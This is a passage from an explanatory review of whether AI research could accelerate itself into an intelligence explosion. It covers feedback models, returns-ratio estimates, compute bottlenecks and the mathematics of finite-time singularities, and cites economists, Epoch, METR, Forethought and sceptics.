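An episode of amplification can also end by itself. Burtsev assumes that any research paradigm, such as a particular kind of neural network, has a frontier, and that progress gets harder as AI approaches it. In his scenarios, the next improvement is twice as hard to make halfway to the frontier as at the start, and five times as hard 80% of the way there. The growing difficulty eventually outweighs any finite gain, so R falls below 1. A new paradigm can move the frontier out and start another episode, much as a new S-curve takes over in Kurzweil's account.

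He ran the model with four strengths of feedback and compared the results with a baseline without feedback. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, halfway to the frontier. He placed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much higher performance on the same tasks, 80% of the way there. The second column below follows from his formula, and the years are counted from 2026.

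| Scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Burtsev chose these parameters rather than estimating them. He set the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050, in line with surveys of experts, and considered half a year a plausible delay. He chose the strength of the gain, the shape of the frontier and the rate at which transmission improves because they produce different kinds of behaviour. A forecaster can therefore use the table to see what follows if a row's assumptions are true, but not to judge which row is likely.

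Feedback affects later milestones much more than earlier ones because it has more time to compound. Even smooth scaling, which never comes near the threshold, brings ASI forward by 22 years but AGI by less than three. Two forecasters could therefore roughly agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree by decades about when ASI will follow.

Crossing the threshold has little visible effect in this model. In the weakly supercritical scenario, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it when AI is about 30% of the way to the frontier, long before AGI. If the gain were about 7% smaller, R would never reach 1, and AGI would come roughly half a year later and ASI roughly two years later. How large R becomes and how long it stays large matter much more than exactly when it passes 1.

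The four scenarios also assume that chips, power stations and data centres keep up with the software. In a separate exercise, Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much effective computing power as AGI and that the supply grows by about 28% a year. If the world has twice the computing power it needs when AGI arrives, his formulas put ASI nearly 16 years later. The wait would be the same in the rapid scenario, where the software alone takes half a year. The hundredfold requirement is another assumption, but the exercise shows that research can amplify itself while people are still waiting for the hardware to use the results.

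### A network of laboratories

One laboratory's improvements also help others, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev extends his model to a network of laboratories by specifying how much each one's gains raise the productivity of every other. The mathematics is the same as for the research sectors of Davidson and his co-authors, and again the network can be above the threshold even when no single laboratory is.

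Suppose that three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 when they work alone, and that each unit of improvement in one laboratory also causes 0.2 units in each of the other two. One unit of improvement in all three then causes 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 units of further improvement in each. Improvements that would have died out in a single laboratory therefore grow when the three share them.

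Burtsev compared three such networks. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts exactly at the threshold. In the second, laboratories below the threshold share freely but put in 20% less research effort. In the third, competing blocs of countries put in 20% more effort, share unevenly and take longer to adopt one another's advances. The competing blocs reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 for the open network and 10.4 for the closed laboratories. The open network moves from AGI to ASI fastest, in 2.8 years, compared with 4.5 for the blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories.

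He chose the strength of the sharing, so his results do not show that openness would shorten the transition in the real world, but they do show that a forecaster who measured the loop inside a single company could miss the threshold. A company might correctly report that its own reproduction number was below 1 while its models, published methods and former employees helped push the whole field above 1.

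## Estimating whether real research clears the threshold

No AI research loop runs without people yet, but people have improved software and chips for decades, and records of that work show how much progress came with each doubling of research effort. If AI systems took over the same research and nothing else changed, their loop would have the same returns ratio and would accelerate if that ratio was above 1.

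A forecaster can estimate the ratio in four steps:

1. Choose an output, such as the computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score on a test.
2. Choose an input, such as the number of researchers in the field.
3. Divide the output's growth rate by the input's growth rate.
4. Correct for anything else that grew over the same period, such as the computing power available for experiments.

In Jones's equation, this division gives λ/β as long as the technology improves at a steady rate.

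Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI models become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at tasks they can already do. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Because growth compounds, the calculation divides the logarithms of these figures, 0.92 and 0.86, which gives 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

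### What falling research productivity implies

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much harder research has become. It defines research productivity as an industry's rate of progress divided by its research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort needed to sustain that pace grew 18-fold. Research productivity in chipmaking therefore fell by about 7% a year. In the US economy as a whole, it has halved about every 13 years.

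These figures show only that β is above zero, though they are often taken as evidence against an intelligence explosion. To find the returns ratio, a forecaster has to compare progress with the growth in effort. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio for chips was about 5. Chips could not do the research themselves, so chipmaking did not explode. For the whole US economy, the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 0.3.

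In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson cite similar ratios for hardware, about 7 for computing in general and 5 for the graphics chips that run AI, though they think both may be somewhat too high.

### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Epoch's later work also covers language models. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as their input in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The table lists these estimates and two others. Its ranges cover either 90% or 95% of the probability.

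| Field | Source | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Efficiency of AI models | Tadepalli | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Linear programming | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | – |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Image recognition | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | – |
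| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms in general | Eth and Davidson | 4 | – |

The figure for algorithms in general is the roughest. Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

They adjusted estimates like these in three ways to get a single range for AI software. Most of the estimates measure how efficiently a model trains, so they leave out gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools added after training. Including these gains might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures also miss, might double it again. These two adjustments brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical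 gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year, which would not happen in a loop that improved only software.

Each adjustment is a judgement rather than a measurement, and any of them could move an estimate across the threshold. The final range also includes very different outcomes. Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month, and ignore crowding among the AI researchers. With a ratio of 0.5, software becomes 13 times as efficient in a year, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With a ratio of 2, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after three and a half months.

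### Choices that move the estimate across 1

Noisy data explain part of the disagreement, but analysts can also get different answers by measuring different outputs. Tadepalli averaged four measures of progress, giving half the weight to the price of running a model. The ratios below use each measure alone and assume the same growth in staff.

| Measure of progress | Gain per year | Returns ratio |
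|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score, adjusted for cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power needed to train an image recogniser | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If a loop with fixed hardware could find only scale-independent gains, it would fall far short of the threshold. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because researchers could still find new methods that work well at today's large scale.

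The choice of input matters just as much. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 is based on staff at leading companies. If he also counted experimental computing power as a research input, the ratio would fall to 0.8. It would rise to 4.4 if he instead used research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number grows by only about 23% a year.

There are good arguments for the wider count. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models rely on "residual connections", which were inspired by work on image recognition, and that companies such as OpenAI often build on academic research. A count of company staff misses that work, which has probably grown more slowly, so it overstates how fast research effort has grown. However, methods from outside the leading companies may not work on the largest models, in which case the narrower count is closer to the truth.

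Using raw prices as the output can also mislead a forecaster. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, which would imply a ratio between about 2.6 and 8. But much of that fall comes from cheaper chips, changes in pricing and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. Mismatched dates are another problem, since Tadepalli's main measure of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025, while his staff figures start in late 2022.

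### When part of the work cannot speed up

All these estimates treat research as a single activity, although AI may speed up only part of it. If half the work on every project is coding, even instantaneous coding would only double a researcher's output.

Real work is usually more flexible. Economists measure the flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero they can't replace each other at all, as with left and right shoes. If a share h of the work cannot speed up and the rest becomes infinitely fast, output rises by a factor of

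(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

as long as σ is below 1. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

| σ | Limit if half of the work cannot speed up | Limit if a tenth cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 6 times | 370 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 or more | none | none |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). When σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", and growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Farming, for example, became far more productive over the last two centuries, but food got cheap and farming shrank as a share of the economy, so further gains now add little to total growth. On this view, AI could automate most tasks without causing explosive growth, because the remaining tasks would limit it.

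In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was escaping this limit. In his model, growth explodes only if computing can readily substitute for other inputs. He derived seven tests, including whether productivity growth is accelerating and whether capital earns a rising share of income. The American data failed five of them. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but at their recent pace they would take about a century to reach the levels his model requires.

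His data predate the current AI boom. His tests also use figures for the whole economy, so a loop inside a few AI companies could pass its threshold well before the tests detected it. The tests are better evidence about a general economic explosion than about one confined to AI research.

Tadepalli found that even with weak links, progress can sometimes accelerate without full automation. The limits in the table rise steeply as the human share of the work shrinks, so acceleration depends on how fast that share shrinks as AI improves. In his model, progress accelerates only if two returns ratios are both above 1. One is for efficiency, or how much work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power. The other is for capability, or the range of tasks they can do, and it measures how fast the limit set by human work rises.

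He estimated the ratio for capability from METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. This time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. With σ at 0.61, the ratio for capability came to 3.45, far above the 1.07 for efficiency.

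When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges himself. The simulations also show that the rate of efficiency gains is the most useful input to measure. Knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

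The high figure for capability depends on how many very long tasks research contains, which Tadepalli inferred from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring. And the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck.

### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

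Researchers test most AI ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Better software lets a data centre run more AI researchers, but it doesn't add chips. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, the effect of adding AI researchers depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when the loop accelerates. If σ between researchers and experimental computing power is above 1, it accelerates when the returns ratio is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power eventually limits research effort, and progress can accelerate without end only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

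One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 suggests that computing power and labor can easily replace each other.

However, researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than computing power as such. The largest models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. The companies did not respond by shifting from experiments to staff. When Whitfill and Wu included the size of the largest models in their analysis, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are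 useless without more large experiments.

Both results rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that fraction to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that this could badly distort the estimate near zero. The high estimate drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

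If σ is exactly 1, the bottleneck slows research without stopping it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power and a third on staff. AI would then account for at most a third of research in the sense used earlier, even if it did all the thinking, so the loop accelerates only if the returns ratio is above 3. This is the same as dividing each estimate by three and keeping the threshold at 1. Ho and Whitfill's own estimates then all fall below the threshold. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.9 to 0.6.

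Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers with fixed hardware can run more experiments. AI systems could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop them as soon as the result is clear. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

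These methods would help, but they may not remove the bottleneck. If the largest models keep growing as software improves, the experiments grow with them, which cancels out the savings. Whitfill and Wu also show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't affect whether growth explodes. It gives researchers a large one-off increase in the number of useful experiments, after which computing power limits them again. AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to escape this limit.

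Historical data are unlikely to settle this, because companies always added staff and computing power together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Other experiments could test whether methods found in small training runs also work in large ones, or measure how much of past software progress came from better training data. Few organisations could run the most informative tests, since checking a method at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model.

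### What eight times as much code is worth

Bottlenecks also affect what a forecaster can conclude from AI companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing more of AI development to its AI systems. It reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa estimated what this means for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the rest. If σ between coding and other work is 1, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

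This estimate hardly depends on σ. When σ is low, coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, so researchers spend less of their time on coding as it gets faster. For code output to rise eightfold, AI must then have sped up coding much more, which leaves researchers a lot of time for other work. With σ at 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times as fast, and a researcher's output would rise by a factor of 2.75. With σ at 2, coding would have to be only 4.8 times as fast, but researchers would spend 83% of their time on it, and their output would rise by a factor of 2.91. We can rule out a strict bottleneck, where σ is zero, because code output could then have at most doubled.

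Kwa's result is more sensitive to the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Researchers may also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for diagramming a project.

When researchers become more productive, the company's overall progress speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa used AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that overall progress rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. The last column below shows the result for each case.

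| Assumption | Output per researcher | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as productive | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| All code is as useful as before | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI mostly speeds up less important code | 2.3–2.7 times | 1.6–1.7 times |
| The same, and AI code is 1.8 times as long | 1.8–2.1 times | 1.4–1.5 times |

If experiments are a strict bottleneck, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, the last column would be close to 1 in every row. If researchers could easily replace experiments, its values would be closer to those in the middle column. Eight times as much code could therefore leave the pace of research almost unchanged or nearly triple it.

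Kwa's own best guess for output per researcher is about 2.5 times, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace, which fits most of the table. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that a later METR assessment attributed most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence.

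### The sceptics' case

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He doubts such growth because ideas get harder to find, some part of the process is likely to become a bottleneck, and physical limits will eventually apply. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess.

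Chipmaking had a returns ratio of about 5, so a ratio above 1 is not extraordinary in itself. The claim that nothing else would hold the loop back is harder to believe. The point about chess depends partly on the scale, as Ord showed by comparing Elo ratings with the odds of winning. But Thorstad is right that more computing power does not guarantee more intelligence. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would achieve little.

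The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away, which would put its reproduction number between about 0.1 and 0.2. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the current pace. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doesn't expect a fast takeoff.

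Naam's figure is a serious objection to claims that the loop has already passed its threshold. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the loop gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. If each link in a two-link loop becomes two to three times as strong, the whole loop becomes roughly five to ten times as strong. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be wrong too.

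Supporters of the explosion hypothesis can also point to the slower feedback loops through chip design and chip production. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that these loops could still produce an explosion if the software loop is too weak. They would also ease the shortage of computing power.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the inference that automating tasks will make progress faster. In a September 2026 note, he points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in AI research, where AI will do any task that people can specify clearly, but people will remain a bottleneck because they will do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He predicts that automating nearly all research tasks "won't be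 a phase change".

He also worries that researchers who all use similar AI models will come up with similar ideas. In Jones's equation, this would lower λ, because added AI researchers would mostly duplicate existing work. If β is 0.4 and λ fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the returns ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the acceleration would end.

But how long people remain a bottleneck is partly a matter of choice. Narayanan wants to keep them in the process to preserve human control, and he suggests regulating research loops that run without them. A company that removed human checks would remove some of the delay, but it might let more mistakes through. Some of the limits he has in mind are also outside the laboratory, and these would slow AI's effects on the world more than they would slow software research, which mostly happens inside data centres.

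Even if AI replaced every researcher, the time research takes would also limit progress. Jones's equation puts no cap on how much research can happen at the same time, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not achieve infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

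## Checking whether shrinking doubling times add up to a finite date

Even if AI research clears the threshold, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the level of the technology may not become infinite on any date. If the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their total time grows without limit. Both sequences shrink towards zero, and a forecaster who has seen only the first few doublings could easily mistake one for the other.

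### Researchers who run on the chips they design

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early case with a finite total. He assumed that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, and that the human ones halve its cost every four years. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. The savings buy more artificial scientists, who cut the cost faster still. His equations are

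dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the whole research community relative to the human one, x is the computing power a dollar buys relative to the starting level, and a is a constant. R measures spending, and equals 1 if a year's spending, at starting prices, buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide.

In the model, the research community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years, not that it would become infinite.

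Ord retells the argument with simpler numbers. If AI researchers run on the chips they improve, each doubling of chip speed makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. With a first doubling of two years, the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a prominent writer on AI risk, used the same series in a mailing-list argument with Hanson. Hanson had pointed out that each gain in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that smarter machines would take longer to improve themselves. Yudkowsky replied that the machines did not need to get smarter. If machines do the research, and computing power doubles with every two years of work as they experience it, each doubling speeds them up, and computing power becomes infinite four years after they match human researchers. He thought this would outpace any increase in a task's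 difficulty.

That last claim is wrong. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, it takes only a quarter less calendar time, and the total is eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much work, every doubling lasts two years and growth is merely exponential. In chipmaking, difficulty has risen much more slowly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured an 18-fold growth in research effort over 21 doublings, which is about 15% more effort per doubling. At that rate the total is 4.7 years. The assumption that every part of the cycle speeds up with the researchers is harder to defend, because a chip factory takes just as long to build when its designers think faster.

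David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, calls this process a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent. If each generation were twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. A 10% gain is enough because the four years would contain infinitely many generations. Chalmers also notes that Yudkowsky, who in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021, later stopped endorsing both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

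### How much faster each generation must be

Chip speeds don't have to double each time for the total time to be finite. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the slowest improvement that would still produce a singularity. Like Kurzweil, he assumed that computers create knowledge and knowledge makes computers faster. Growth changes from exponential to singular somewhere between speed proportional to knowledge and speed proportional to the square of knowledge. Moravec had not expected a singularity in that range.

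Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed down the boundary between growth that stays finite on every date and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. A percentage growth rate that rises with the logarithm of the level, as in Kurzweil's model of network effects, gives a double exponential, which stays finite. Moravec found that multiplying this rate by the logarithm of that logarithm gives a triple exponential, which also stays finite, and that he could keep adding logarithmic factors in the same way. But raising the last factor to any power above 1 produced a singularity at a finite date.

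Ord restates the finding in terms of generations of machines. There is a singularity if the nth generation is faster than the first by a factor of more than n log(n) log(log(n))…, with the logarithms continuing in the same pattern. A factor of n is not quite enough, and n² is more than enough. In the table, the first generation takes two years to design, and the design time of later generations is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines that do the work.

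| Design time of the nth generation | Years for 10 generations | For 1,000 | For 1,000,000 | For all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/n years | 5.9 | 15.0 | 28.8 | no limit |
| 2/n² years | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Half that of the one before | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the millionth generation takes about a minute to design, and the total still has no limit.

### Growth between exponential and singular

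The equation used so far, dA/dt = kA^r, hides this middle ground, because growth in it has a singular date whenever r is above 1. Ord therefore replaces the power of A with any function of the level:

dA/dt = f(A)

The time needed for a small rise dA is dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the singular date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite and f is positive at every level on the way, the technology reaches infinity at t*. If the integral is infinite, the technology never reaches infinity. Growth is super-exponential under the weaker condition that f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit.

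The function A log A meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Its percentage growth rate is log A, which has no upper limit, but the integral is infinite, and the solution is the double exponential

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If growth follows this rule from a level of 2 and the first doubling takes two years, the next three take 1.17, 0.83 and 0.64 years. A thousand doublings take 20 years and a million take 40. With r = 2 and the same first doubling, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

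Ord suggests that this kind of growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as A grows, in proportion to the logarithm of A. But he considers the range of conditions that produce it narrow in continuous models, since a little crowding or rising difficulty would be enough to prevent it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time that each trip round the loop takes.

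### Why steps of fixed length rule out a singularity

A microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker produces feedback in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. People usually don't notice such short steps, so a smooth equation describes the noise well. Research loops can take months, and with steps that long, a smooth equation can be badly wrong.

Suppose a loop takes a month and adds A² to the level A each time. The smooth version, dA/dt = A² from a starting level of 1, reaches infinity at the end of the first month. The stepwise version does this instead:

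| Month | Level at the end | Growth factor | Doubling time, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 19 |
| 3 | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 43 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 1,807 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 11 trillion | 3.3 million | 1.4 |

After a year the level has 834 digits, but it is still finite. It will stay finite on every later date, because only a finite number of months come before any date and each adds a finite amount. This would also be true with larger steps, or with variable ones as long as none is shorter than some minimum. The same kind of delay sets the maximum growth rate in Burtsev's model.

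The last column shows why falling doubling times can mislead. They drop by almost half each month, much like the series that adds up to four years, but each month also contains about twice as many doublings as the month before. Each month's doublings therefore still take a month in total. Ord defines the doubling time as the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation, so it can fall to zero purely because the gains get bigger, while the generation time stays the same.

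His own example is a measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Fitting dA/dt = kA^r to those three months would give an exponent above 2.5 and a singularity within about two more months. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, the level follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never reaches a singularity. The measure would still grow about 310-fold in the first year, compared with threefold at a steady 10% a month.

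Ord gets the same result when he treats research as continuous improvement, which is closer to how laboratories work, instead of a series of separate steps. He uses a smooth equation with a delay, in which today's speed of progress depends on the level of the technology some fixed time ago. If the delay is three months, the AI systems that already exist determine the speed for the next three months, and that speed is finite. The same is true of each later three-month period.

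### When variable steps reach infinity

A singularity becomes possible again if the steps themselves keep getting shorter. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many steps finish before any given date, so the level is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite amount, the level can never rise by more than that amount.

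The two conditions are also enough. Because the gains have no limit, a finite number of generations will pass any level, however high, and those generations will finish before the date that the generation times add up to.

If the nth step lasts 1/n of a month, the steps fail the Zeno condition, although each is shorter than the last. The third and fourth steps each last at least a quarter of a month, so together they take at least half a month. The next four each last at least an eighth, so they also take at least half a month together. The same is true of the next eight, the next sixteen and so on, so the total grows without limit. If the first step instead lasts a month and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the time left until the two-month mark always equals the length of the step just finished, so the total never passes two months.

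The size of the gains hardly affects whether growth reaches a singularity. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth step lasts 1/n of a month and multiplies the level A by 2^A. In the second, the nth step lasts 1/n^1.01 of a month and adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at 1, the first reaches a 620-digit level after four steps, in a little over two months. The second takes about 100 months to reach its singularity, and after 90 of them its level is only about 225. We can therefore know whether growth has a singularity and still know very little about how fast it will be over any period people care about.

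### Generation times in the three AI loops

Given the theorem, the important questions are how long the real feedback loops take and how far AI could shorten them. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (March 2025) separates three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or works with robots to build more chips. The table combines its estimates with those in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025).

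| Loop | Main delay |
|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model, much less for fine-tuning |
| Chip technology | Weeks to start making a new design, about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist |
| Chip production | Years to build a new factory |

The 12-month figure is a rough estimate that assumes the number of AI chips doubles as fast as the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue from them. A company could also fill its own data centres with new chips sooner by buying a larger share of the supply.

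Ord gives a wider range of generation times, from seconds for an AI agent to rewrite the program that gives it tools and instructions, to possibly decades for a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips. The very fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that kept rewriting its own tools around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of improvements. Ord doubts that the generation time of any important loop can get arbitrarily close to zero, and suggests requiring leading laboratories to report these times.

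### Whether retraining stops the acceleration

A common objection to a software explosion is based on the three months of training. AI researchers might discover better methods every day, but if they have to train a new model from scratch to benefit from them, progress has to wait for the training run.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress but not stop it. A method that makes training twice as efficient can produce a better model in the same time or an equally good model in half the time. By his central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which goes into halving the training time, so progress takes about 20% longer to accelerate.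 Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

This reply assumes that companies can split training across enough chips to finish it sooner, and that training runs have been getting shorter as research speeds up. Davidson also tried a harsher case, in which AI suddenly takes over all the research while training still takes 100 or 30 days. The table gives the months from that point until his equations reach infinity.

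| Doublings of software before its pace doubles | No retraining | Training starts at 30 days | Training starts at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining now makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training has already become much shorter or a lot of progress comes from changes that need no retraining, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and more efficient ways to run a model. He calls the work a rough note and considers the values in the last row extreme.

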